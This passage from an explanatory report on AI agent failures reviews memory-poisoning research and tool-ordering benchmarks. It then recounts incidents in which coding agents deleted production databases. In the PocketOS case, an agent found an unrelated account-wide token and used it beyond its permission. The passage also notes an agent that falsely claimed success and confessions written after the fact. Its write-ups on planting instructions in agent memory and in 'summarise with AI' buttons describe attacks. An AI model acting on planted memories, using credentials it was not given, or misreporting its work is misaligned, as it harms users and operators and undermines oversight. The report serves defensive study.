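| Consistency check before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Language model judges each record before saving | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Less weight for unreliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
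| Several defences combined | 4% | 12% | 14% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that checks before saving have a structural blind spot at levels 2 and 3. The case is convincing for fragments, because such a check judges one record at a time. To show that fragments work together, the researchers removed records from the context and measured how much the answer changed. If removing record $i$ changes the answer by $\Delta_i$, and removing both $i$ and $j$ changes it by $\Delta_{ij}$, the interaction is

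$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}.$$

Suppose a false answer depends on both records. Removing either one or both corrects it completely, so the interaction is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If each record independently contributes half of the effect, the interaction is $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$. The average in the level 2 cases was 0.18, which suggests that the fragments depended on one another to some extent.

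This dependence also makes the attack fragile. With pre-save checks, 39% of level 2 attacks failed because the agent had saved the fragments but never retrieved the complete set. Giving less weight to unreliable sources worked far better against level 2 attacks than against those at the other two levels.

The evidence that defences tend to miss dormant records is weaker. The language-model judge reduced successful attacks by about three-quarters at both level 1 and level 3. More attacks still succeeded at level 3 largely because more had succeeded there without a defence. The paper's example of a dormant record is an instruction to copy financial reports to an outside address at the end of the month, which a careful check could flag long before then.

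### The same text in five memory systems

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted text through much longer periods of work. The benchmark has 155 trajectories, or sequences of tasks, in four domains: office work, travel, banking and Slack. Each task is a new session with a fresh context, but the memory carries over. The researchers add the planted text to one tool result, usually in the first session, and the agent then continues with ordinary tasks.

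In 93 trajectories, all the tasks belong to one domain. Another 31 mix domains, and the last 31 mix domains after the memory has been filled with about 48 sessions of harmless conversation. The table gives results for five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. "Affected" means that the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Memory system | Text saved | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Affected, with optimised text | Affected, after a long harmless history |
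|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% | 5% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% | 3% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% | 5% |

The figures in the first four columns come from single-domain trajectories. A language model produced the optimised version by repeatedly rewriting the text to suit each memory system.

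Four of the systems saved the planted text almost every time and differed mainly in how often they retrieved it. A-MEM searches notes about whole sessions, and Memora can return the original record of a session, so both often retrieved the text. Graphiti also stores the original, but its searches return short facts about how things are related. In one banking run, those facts did not include the planted text.

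Mem0 saves only the facts that a model extracts from a session, which sometimes removes the planted text. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) reports a similar result in a simulated office. Across five memory designs, agents saved about 98% of planted content and acted on about 60%. Only agents using Mem0 or ExpeL, which also transforms content before storing it, failed to save some of the planted content.

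With the original wording, the agent did what the attacker wanted in about a quarter of the tasks where it retrieved the text (14% with Mem0). The optimised wording raised this share for every system. For Letta, it rose from 24% to 64%.

Attacks were much less effective when the memory already held a long history. Mixing domains accounts for part of the drop in the last column, but every system was also less affected than in mixed-domain runs without the history. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8%, probably because the planted text had to compete with many other notes. Tests that start with an empty memory may therefore overstate the risk to an agent that has been working for months. Even so, a small share of affected tasks can add up over a long run. With Memora, 5% of later tasks were affected, but 45% of the runs contained at least one affected task.

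Planted text can also spread within the memory. An agent that follows a false rule may save a record of having done so, which then looks like a precedent. With the original wording, in between 18% and 40% of the tasks where the agent retrieved the planted text, it retrieved at least one such record.

### Companies that plant recommendations

The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory concerns advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, written to influence what an assistant remembers. Many websites have a button for summarising a page with AI. In these cases, the button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request that also asked it to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

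The companies were real businesses in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Free tools make it easy to add such buttons to a website, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to get cited more often in AI answers.

These findings show that companies are attempting this, but not that it works. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the request or whether anyone received worse advice. It acknowledges that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour previously reported in its own Copilot could no longer be reproduced. Its account of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. It calls the technique widespread, but the figure of 50 prompts is hard to interpret without knowing how many links it examined.

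Microsoft reports that its red team saw memory poisoning at "high frequency" in simulated attacks on deployed agents, often through instructions hidden in outside content, though it again gives no counts.

### What stricter memory costs

An agent that saves and retrieves less is harder to poison, but it may also forget things its users need. In the runs with a long history, Yang and colleagues asked the systems about the earlier harmless conversations. A-MEM and Memora answered the most questions correctly, at 77% and 75%, and planted text also affected them most. Five systems are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits what happened when Microsoft's email assistant began checking its notes.

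A filter can try to block only the harmful text. Dash and colleagues tested four filters designed to detect hidden instructions. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of planted texts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. Suppose 10 of the shop's next 10,000 emails contain planted text. PromptArmor would catch about 7 of them and block about 100 harmless emails. That may be acceptable, but another filter, CommandSans, caught only 52% of planted texts and flagged 45% of harmless ones, so it would block about 4,500 harmless emails. PromptArmor caught 84% of the more obvious attacks but only 43% of those without obvious signs, and adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help.

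Memory filters can be too strict or too lenient. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes one configuration that rejected every candidate memory, including harmless ones, which left the agent with no memory. Another accepted harmful entries when they were confidently worded.

Defences don't always reduce accuracy so much. In tests by Gao and colleagues, combined defences cut the attack success rate from 63% to 11% overall, while accuracy on tasks without planted text fell only from 94.4% to 93.8%. Accuracy could fall further in production, because real correspondence may contain more legitimate messages that resemble attacks, such as an email from a supplier that really has moved.

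Torres and colleagues propose rules with three levels of strictness for saving memories, along with a screen that checks them again at retrieval. At the middle level, a language model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for its usefulness $u$, its reliability $r$ and how well its origin is established, $o$. It also gives a score $t$ for the type of content, which is 1 for an instruction but only 0.1 for contact details. The system saves the candidate if

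$$0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 \quad\text{and}\quad t(1-o) < 0.6.$$

An email from an untrusted sender has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction in that email gets a risk score of $1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$, so the system rejects it. A new address from the same sender gets only $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. If the model rates the address as essential, the first condition is also met, even with a reliability score of zero. Under this rule, the system would therefore save a false change of address, the paper's own example of an attack, and rely on the retrieval screen to catch it. Torres and colleagues report that their defences greatly reduce successful attacks with little loss of usefulness.

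If the agent recorded where each memory came from, it could treat the new address from the supplier's email as an unconfirmed claim. In a later post on protecting memory, Microsoft (2026) recommends keeping such records and rechecking memories for relevance, age and tampering before using them. Microsoft 365 Copilot already compares explicit requests to save a memory with what the user intended, and logs every update, but the post doesn't include figures on how many attacks these measures stop.

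Recording the source of each memory helps less against recommendation poisoning. When someone clicks one of the summary buttons, the assistant receives the request as the user's own message, so the saved note may appear to come from the user. Microsoft has also suggested requiring outside approval for every memory update. That could expose the hidden request, unless reviewers tire of repeated approvals, as they did in the red team's tests.

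## Required tool calls skipped or made in the wrong order

An agent can have the right facts and rules in its context and still skip a required step. The shop's agent might refund the water bottle without looking up the order, because the customer has already said what it cost. Nobody notices the skipped lookup if she was right, but the shop loses money when another customer remembers too high a price. The measurements of this failure come from test environments, so they show how agents skip steps but not how often they do so on live systems.

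### How to write down a rule about order

To check the order of an agent's steps, software needs only part of the trace, namely the tools the agent called and the arguments it gave them. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, write this as a list:

$$\tau = [(t_0,a_0),\ (t_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ (t_{l-1},a_{l-1})]$$

Here $t_i$ is the tool called at step $i$, $a_i$ are that call's arguments, and $l$ is the number of calls. A required call must appear in the list, and a forbidden call must not. An ordering rule specifies which of two calls must come first. Any of these rules can fix some arguments and leave the rest open, so "look up an order" and "look up this order" are different requirements.

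An ordering rule can be conditional or positive. A conditional rule applies only if the agent makes a certain call. For example, if the agent issues a refund, it must have looked up the order first. An agent that issues no refund satisfies this rule, as it should when the customer decides she no longer wants one. A positive rule requires both calls in the right order, so an agent that makes neither call breaks it.

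### Four ways to fetch a monitor

Anand and colleagues' main example is a company manual for obtaining hardware. If an item is in stock, the agent must assign a warehouse picker to fetch it and must not create a purchase order. If the item is out of stock, the manual has further branches, such as looking for a refurbished unit before buying a new one. The agent can't know which branch applies until it checks the inventory.

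In one scenario, an employee needs a Dell monitor, which is in stock. Four rules apply. The agent must check the inventory, it must assign a picker, the check must come before the assignment, and the agent must not create a purchase order. The table shows one trace that follows the rules and three that don't.

| Calls in the trace | Rules broken | Final database |
|---|---|---|
| Check inventory, assign picker | None | Picker assigned |
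| Assign picker | Inventory check missing, so nothing precedes the assignment | Picker assigned |
| Assign picker, check inventory | Inventory check comes too late | Picker assigned |
| Check inventory, assign picker, create purchase order | Forbidden purchase order | Picker assigned, purchase order created |

The first three traces end with the same database, because looking up the stock doesn't change it. A test that compares only the final database with the expected one would pass those three and fail only the last trace.

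The agent that skipped the stock check was lucky that the item was in stock. Suppose 95% of the items that employees request are in stock. An agent that always assigns a picker without checking would leave the database in the correct state 95% of the time. From that score, a reader would probably conclude that the agent is reliable with occasional lapses, but it mishandles every request for an out-of-stock item.

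*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for apparent successes that hide a breach of procedure. It reports that in tests of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral, compliance with procedure was unrelated to success rate, speed or conversation quality.

The exact form of an ordering rule also matters. In the formal version that Anand and colleagues give, "the check precedes the assignment" means that the trace contains some check followed later by some assignment:

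$$\exists\, i<j:\quad t_i=\text{check},\quad t_j=\text{assign}.$$

A trace that assigns a picker, checks the inventory and then assigns a second picker satisfies this formula, because its last two calls are in the right order. To rule it out, every assignment needs an earlier check:

$$\forall j:\quad t_j=\text{assign}\ \Rightarrow\ \exists\, i<j:\ t_i=\text{check}.$$

This is the conditional form, which accepts an agent that does nothing. A strict test therefore needs both formulas.

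A list of calls also leaves out tool results and messages, so it doesn't show whether the agent took account of what a lookup returned. It can't show whether the customer agreed to her refund either, unless the agent records her answer through a tool.

### Turning a manual into tests

Writing such rules by hand takes a long time. One manual that Anand and colleagues used, on aircraft cabin safety, has 16,644 words and comes with 148 tools. They had GPT-5.4 write the tests and looked for mistakes with a solver, a program that searches for cases that satisfy a set of logical conditions.

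1. Software splits the manual into passages, and the model finds references between them.
2. Software selects a few passages, and the model writes a task with fixed facts, such as that the monitor is in stock.
3. The model writes the checks that a trace must pass.
4. Separately, the model describes each relevant tool by its preconditions and postconditions. Assigning a picker, for example, requires an earlier inventory check.
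5. The solver looks for a trace of up to 16 calls that passes every check but breaks a precondition. If it finds one, either the checks are too weak or the tool descriptions are too strict, and the model proposes a repair.
6. The solver then looks for traces that the tool descriptions allow but that fail exactly one check. That check may be too strict, so the model decides whether to remove it.

In the monitor example, the first draft of the checks required both calls but didn't specify their order. The solver returned the reversed trace from the table, and the repair added the ordering rule.

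The model generated 703 candidate tests, of which 285 made it into the benchmark. Most of the rest still had conflicts after five rounds of repair. The benchmark covers six domains: company operations, cabin safety, a doctor's work in a video game, and customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company.

The same model wrote both descriptions, so it could have made the same mistake in each, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. Anand and colleagues inspected every test that passed the automatic validation and found no shared mistakes, but they found some checks that were too strict. One required the agent to give a diabetic patient cookies, although the manual lists other suitable foods elsewhere. They may have missed some errors. In one published test, the patient has a faint glow. The manual excerpt prescribes anti-radiation medication for this, but the checks require bed rest.

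### Mostly missing calls

Anand and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and four open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters five times on every task. They call these frontier models, but all six are much smaller than the leading systems. None complied consistently. On the telecoms tasks, for instance, the best model, GPT-5.4-mini, passed 57% of its attempts.

The runs produced 10,895 failed checks.

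| Why the check failed | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call with the right arguments | 6,349 | 58% |
| The agent never made the call that an ordering rule depends on | 2,006 | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| The agent did none of several acceptable things | 105 | 1% |

In about three-quarters of the failures, the agent skipped a required call, while only 2% were purely errors of order. When an agent seems to have made calls in the wrong order, it has usually skipped one.

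The figures exaggerate the difference because they are counts of failed checks rather than failed runs. In the monitor example, an agent that skips the inventory check breaks two rules, while an agent that checks too late breaks only one. Without the 2,006 failures in the second row, there are still about 25 missing calls for every case of misordering.

A required call also counts as missing if the agent looked up the wrong item, so a missing call is not always a skipped step. An agent that calls no tools fails every check for a required call. Claude Haiku 4.5 replied in text without calling any tools in 21% of its failed cabin-safety runs.

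Still, the tools that agents most often failed to call were mostly lookups. Five lookups (item details, inventory, orders, flight status and examining a patient) account for 1,931 of the missing calls, or about 30%.

Skipped lookups also explain some of the forbidden calls. Agents created a forbidden purchase order 178 times, and they would often have known not to if they had checked the inventory. But skipped lookups don't explain the most common forbidden call in the three customer-service domains, which was transferring the customer to a human when, under the policy, the agent should have handled the request. This happened 224 times.

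### Looking first is not enough

Anand and colleagues also measured how often agents changed something before looking anything up. Qwen3.6, the best model overall in their tests, never did this on the shop or airline tasks, and they suggest that looking things up first explains its success on those tasks.

The evidence for this is mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma4 never acted before looking something up on the shop tasks either, yet they got worse results. On cabin safety, Qwen3.6 acted before looking anything up in 38% of its attempts, slightly more often than Claude Haiku 4.5. The number of lookups may matter more than whether the first call is a lookup. In the shop runs that passed, Qwen3.6 made an average of 4.1 lookups, while the other models made between 1.8 and 2.6.

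In one shop task, a customer asks to swap one item in an order for another and charge the difference to a particular payment method. Qwen3.6 made six lookups, which showed that the order could no longer be changed, so it did not change it and passed all five attempts. Gemma4 and a smaller Qwen model looked up the order once and changed it immediately, and both failed all five attempts.

Those two models each made one lookup before acting. In the original mock shop, an order's record includes its status, so that lookup may well have returned the fact that ruled out the change. If so, they failed because they ignored the result, and more lookups might not have helped.

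### The same mistake under different names

*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) appears at first to contradict the 2% figure. It tested 19 models with simulated users who were sometimes vague, hostile or inconsistent. Each of its 234 tasks was run with seven kinds of user, one cooperative and six difficult, for a total of 1,638 tests. To pass, an agent has to make every essential call, follow the ordering rules and leave the right final state. GPT-5.4 did best, passing 37% of all tests and 44% of those with cooperative users.

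Yang and colleagues then had a language model classify the failed runs of four models. "Incorrect tool sequence" was the most common category for all four.

The two results are compatible because the studies classify skipped lookups differently. Yang and colleagues assign each failed run to one category by applying rules in a fixed order. If the agent left out a required change, the run counts as premature termination or partial completion. If it made the changes but skipped a required lookup, the run counts as an incorrect sequence. An agent that assigns a picker without checking the inventory would therefore have a sequence error in their study, but a missing call in the other.

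*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses a third approach. Its agents write code that operates replicas of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar. The test compares the state of the service before and after the run and ignores the steps in between. The table shows how each study would treat the same mistakes.

| What the agent does | Anand and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Pysklo and colleagues |
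|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a change without the required lookup | Missing call | Incorrect sequence | Passes if the change is right |
| Makes the change first and looks afterwards | Misordering | Incorrect sequence | Passes if the change is right |
| Leaves out a required change | Missing call | Premature termination or partial completion | Fails |
| Makes a forbidden change | Forbidden call | Unauthorised call | Fails |

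Yang and colleagues' sequence category also has problems. Their software treats some tools whose names begin with "get" or "search" as changing the state, so an agent that calls one too early may be classed as having acted before looking, when it seems only to have looked. A run with both a missing change and a sequence error goes into one of the earlier categories, which hides the sequence error. The category's share therefore can't be compared directly with the 2% for misordering.

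### When the final state is the better test

Pysklo and colleagues chose not to check traces. They argue that comparing an agent's calls with an expected list penalises valid alternatives and doesn't guarantee the intended result. The cookies example supports the first point. A well-written ordering rule is less restrictive than a complete list of calls, but it can still exclude a reasonable approach that its writer didn't think of.

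Their test also checks for more than the desired result. A run fails if it makes any unexpected change to the database, except in fields the test ignores, such as timestamps. This would catch the unwanted purchase order even if nobody had thought to forbid it.

Neither method catches every failure. Testing the final state is enough for a company that only cares whether the right files end up in the right folder. But if a safety check must come before a dangerous operation, the final state may not show whether the agent ran the check first. Applying both tests, as Yang and colleagues do, catches more failures, but either test can then wrongly fail a good run.

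The error analysis in Agent-Diff doesn't show how often agents make calls in the wrong order, because none of its six broad categories is specifically about order. Pysklo and colleagues had a language model annotate 4,032 runs, then grouped its findings into these categories. Reasoning failures appeared in 54% of the runs and wrong parameters in 43%.

They did find that eight of the nine models scored higher in runs where the agent verified prerequisites. The difference ranged from about 2 to 13 points and was statistically clear for three models. This is only a correlation, and they warn that task difficulty could explain some of it.

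### Why agents skip lookups

The manual was in the agent's context throughout Anand and colleagues' tests, so missing instructions can't explain the skipped steps. Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to overconfidence, but they didn't measure confidence, so this is an interpretation of the models' behaviour. They also describe the opposite failure, in which models refuse or stop when a request is unclear instead of finding out more.

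A simpler explanation for some cases may be that the agent already had every argument it needed for the call. The customer who wanted to swap an item gave the order, both items and the payment method in her message, so nothing in the tool forced the agent to look further. A lookup that supplies a missing argument is harder to skip than one that only confirms that an action is allowed. None of the three studies tested this explanation.

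### Clearer tool descriptions

An agent may also leave out a call because it doesn't know the right tool. Pysklo and colleagues measured how much documentation helps by running the same tasks with and without a description of the service's interface. With the description, the share of tasks completed rose by 7 percentage points. A score that gives partial credit rose by only 2.4 points, and that increase could be due to chance.

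Documentation helped most with tools the models probably hadn't seen in training. In July 2025, after the training data of most of the tested models ended, the file service Box released an interface that lets other software manage its "hubs", which organise shared content. Documentation raised scores by 19 points on tasks involving hubs and by 3 on other Box tasks. In one task, without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an unrelated feature and then claimed success. With documentation, it created the hub, added the eight files and checked that they were there.

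When the prompt described all four services instead of only the relevant one, the average score was about the same as with no documentation. On tasks for Linear, a project-management service, the score was 4 points lower.

These results compare some documentation with none, so they don't test whether clarifying a vague description helps. They also measure task success, not whether the agent made every required lookup. Better descriptions are a reasonable remedy for unfamiliar tools, but the agent skipped the inventory checks even though the rule was visible.

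Anand and colleagues suggest that prompting or further training could teach smaller models to look before they act. They didn't test this.

### Fixed workflows and enforced preconditions

In most of the production systems that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews, developers fix the order of the steps in advance. A fixed workflow for the monitor would always check the inventory first and then give the result to the model, so the agent couldn't skip the check or do it out of order. Pan and colleagues didn't measure how much fixing the order reduces failures.

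The drawback is that developers have to anticipate every branch. The hardware manual has different procedures for items in stock, items arriving soon and items that will take longer. A workflow that covers only the common case will either stop at an unusual request or handle it wrongly.

An enforced precondition leaves the agent more freedom because the model still chooses its own steps, and the harness or tool rejects a call only if its conditions aren't met. Requiring an inventory check before assigning a picker would prevent the error both in the trace that skipped the check and in the one that reversed the two calls. But an agent could still meet that requirement by checking the stock of keyboards and then assigning a picker for a monitor.

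A better precondition requires that the agent has checked the same item and that the result was "in stock". The corresponding rule for purchase orders requires the result "out of stock", so it would also block the forbidden order. These rules work even if the agent ignores the result, because the harness checks it too.

The tool could also look up the stock itself whenever the agent tries to assign a picker, so that the agent has no lookup to skip. The mock shop's exchange tool already checks payment methods this way. Such a check still doesn't show that the agent is working on the right system, and the stock could change between two steps.

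A refusal helps only if the agent responds sensibly, and there is some indirect evidence that agents can. When agents had documentation, 55% of the runs in which Pysklo and colleagues found a formatting or code error still ended in success, which suggests that agents often learn from error messages. Runs in which the agent repeated the same failed action scored lower for eight of the nine models. The refusal should therefore name the missing step, for example "check the inventory for this item first", so that the agent has something else to try.

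Someone also has to write the preconditions. Anand and colleagues generated tool descriptions in the right form, but used them to validate tests, not to block calls. More than half of their candidate tests were discarded, so a company would be unwise to enforce automatically generated rules without reviewing them. If the harness enforces a wrong rule, it stops legitimate work rather than producing a misleading test score.

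Preconditions also can't enforce the last step. In one cabin-safety test, a passenger refuses to stow his bag and shouts at the crew. The agent must classify the misconduct, notify the captain, try to calm the passenger and coordinate a report. If it stops before the report, the harness has no later call to block.

The harness could instead compare the trace with a list of required calls before it accepts the agent's final message, and have the agent continue if any are missing. But the right list depends on the case. The manual allows restraints for the most serious misconduct, but in this test the agent must not record the use of restraints. If the harness chooses the list based on the agent's classification of the passenger, an early misclassification would make it enforce the wrong procedure.

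## Valid tool calls in the wrong environment or without permission

A tool call can follow every rule about sequence and arguments and still do damage because it reaches the wrong system. Suppose the shop has a live database with real orders and a test copy where developers try out changes. Clearing the order table is routine in the test copy, but the same call with the live database's address destroys the shop's order records.

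An environment is a setup in which software runs. Many teams keep a staging environment, a copy of production for testing changes. An agent can tell the two apart only from text in its context, such as an address, a file name or a remark by the user, and that text may be missing or misleading.

An agent working in a test copy can also damage live files if the copy links to them. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to other locations, in this case the live files. When the agent cleared out the copy, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files along with about 7,300 that it was supposed to delete. The account is based on one Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

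Agents may also treat a credential they find as permission to use it. An API token is a string of characters that a program sends to a service to prove whose account it is acting for. The service can check that the token is valid, but not whether anyone meant the agent to have it. If the shop's agent found the accountant's token in an old settings file, the payment company would accept it.

An agent can also destroy live systems while fixing a small mistake. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a website with Terraform, a program that builds and destroys whole server setups. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, he forgot to upload the file that records what already exists, so the agent created duplicates. He asked it to identify the duplicates, then uploaded the file. The agent ran a "destroy" command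 on everything the file described, including a second live website and a database with two and a half years of records. Amazon restored the data in about a day.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database. The two main accounts come from the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and from the hosting company Railway, in a statement by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. With press reports on the recovery, they give this sequence:

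1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch. Crane doesn't describe the task or the mismatch further.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway's servers.
3. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account.
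4. It sent Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the token and the volume's ID. Railway carried it out immediately. The same deletion through Railway's website would have waited 48 hours.
5. The volume contained the production data, and its backups disappeared with it. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.
6. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes and later restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping them rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails.
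7. On Sunday evening, Railway restored the data within an hour from internal disaster backups, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Αδιανόητο* (2026).

### Where the PocketOS reports conflict

Nobody seems to have asked the agent to clean anything up. Crane writes that it acted "entirely on its own initiative", and Railway also states that nobody told it to delete a database. Java Companion's *How Claude Deleted a Production Database in 9 Seconds* says instead that the agent was asked for a database migration and interpreted this as an instruction to clear the environment. Crane's and Railway's accounts are closer to the event and more credible, though Railway may be relying on Crane for this point. Crane's post quotes the deletion command and the agent's later explanation but not the original request, so outsiders can't check what the agent was asked to do.

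The reports also differ on how much data was recovered. Techzine reports that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the last few months, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry, lists significant data loss. Both descriptions fit the situation on Saturday, when PocketOS was running on the old backup. Railway later said the customer was back "with all their data". Crane confirmed the recovery in a post dated 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The evidence therefore best supports a full recovery, though PocketOS may still have had to merge the recovered data with whatever its customers entered over the weekend.

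Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted and that every one is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Railway replies that it already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that its setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both have a point, because most of the limits Railway lists restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. If Crane's token was for managing his live service's domains, it might have been able to delete the production volume even with its access restricted to that project.

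It is also unclear how a staging task reached production data. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This could mean that one volume served both or that the agent had the wrong ID. Neither Crane's account nor Railway's establishes which.

### Replit, Supabase and a television season

In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit reportedly deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Replit's chief executive responded publicly. The customer eventually recovered the data, according to *Google's AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive, Issues Groveling Apology* (Landymore). As far as the reports show, the agent wasn't confused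 by a hidden link or an ambiguous address.

In July 2026, an agent confused a live database with a disposable one. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the agent then ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares versions of a database's structure. To make the comparison, Prisma can use a "shadow database", a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database.

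Prisma reset all 22 tables, which contained users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It rebuilt the structure from outdated files that didn't include two of the tables, so those two were not recreated. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

The technical account is detailed and plausible, but it comes from one anonymous developer, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) attributes it to a developer's report. The entry lists three reports. The first is the developer's own Reddit post, and the other two appear to add no independent confirmation.

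The evidence for the October 2026 story about a deleted television season is much weaker. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet cited unnamed sources who claimed that Mastiff, a production company, had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had erased the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that the edit was gone and moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the backup system also failed, but the raw footage survived.

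TV4's position on the cause changed during the day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then denied that an agent had acted independently, which left open the possibility that a person had been using one. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI". The loss of the edit is confirmed, but the findings are private and Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment, so outsiders still can't rule out either human error or an agent failure.

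### Why a confession doesn't establish the cause

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of verifying and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this reply as the agent admitting its failures on the record, and many news reports put it in the headline.

The model wrote that reply after the deletion, from a context that contained its rules, the deletion command and a question from an unhappy user. It could read what it had done, but it had no record of the computation that led it to choose the call. When a model explains its reasons afterwards, it generates a plausible explanation that may not match what happened. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* similarly advises caution about some details of the case because they come from the chatbot.

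An engineer can check parts of a confession against the trace. If the trace contains no lookup of Railway's documentation, the agent's statement that it didn't read the documentation is probably right. But the engineer can't confirm from any log that the agent "guessed". The agent also said it had broken a rule against destructive git commands. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the agent may have broken the spirit of that rule but not its wording.

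The Replit agent's account of the incident was even less reliable. It included claims that the agent had "panicked" and had destroyed months of work. Nobody can verify the panic, and the loss wasn't permanent, because the owner recovered the data.

A better way to find the cause would be to restore the agent to the moment before the deletion and run it many times, changing one thing in its context. If it stopped deleting the volume when told that the volume served production, missing information would be a likely cause. If it still deleted the volume, the cause would be something else. None of the published accounts describes such a test.

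An agent's report of its own mistake can still be a useful warning if it comes quickly. In the Supabase case, the agent stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database, which gave him an early chance to limit the damage.

### The model's error and the access behind it

In each case, the loss depended on what the agent did and on what its access allowed.

| Incident | Agent's reported error | Access that allowed the damage | What is confirmed |
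|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleted a volume to fix a credential problem, without asking | Account-wide token in a readable file, immediate deletion | Founder and hosting company agree on the deletion |
| Replit | Deleted live data during a code freeze | Power to delete live data during the freeze | Press reports and a public response from Replit's chief executive |
| Supabase | Gave the live database's address as a disposable one | Full rights over the live database | One developer's account |
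| Television edit | Unknown | Access to the production server, according to unnamed sources | The edit is lost, but TV4 denies that AI was the cause |

Crane stresses that PocketOS was using a leading model with explicit safety rules. Better models may make fewer such errors, but the remaining ones can still do serious damage. Suppose an agent makes one destructive mistake in 10,000 tasks and a company runs 200 tasks a day. The company can expect a mistake about every 50 days. With a model ten times as reliable, it can expect one about every 500 days. If the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete the database, it can make the same mistake without losing any data.

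Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway. He quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop calls from destroying production environments. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* notes that he also faced criticism. Many commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, argued that he should have known what his token allowed and kept his own backups elsewhere. These criticisms are compatible, because Crane could have prevented the loss by removing the token and Railway could have prevented it by delaying the deletion.

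### Narrow credentials

The strongest protection is to give the agent no credential that permits the damage, because this doesn't depend on the model's judgement or a person's attention. A staging agent should have a token that works only in staging, and an agent that manages domains should have one that can't delete storage. In the Supabase case, the command's name suggests a harmless comparison, but an account that could read tables and not drop them would still have blocked the reset.

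But a narrow token doesn't help if the agent can find a broader one. The PocketOS agent responded to a credential problem by looking for another credential, and tighter permissions will create more situations where an agent might do the same. The operator also has to keep other people's tokens out of any files the agent can read, and preferably run the agent in a sandbox with no access to production.

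Railway recommends connecting agents through a service that keeps no tokens on the user's disk and limits the agents to chosen projects and a fixed set of tools. An agent with access to the wrong project could still misuse a permitted tool, and one that can also run shell commands might still find a token elsewhere, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

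Narrow credentials take time to set up, and some agents need permission to take destructive actions. For example, an agent that manages temporary test servers needs to be able to delete them.

### Confirmation and approval by habit

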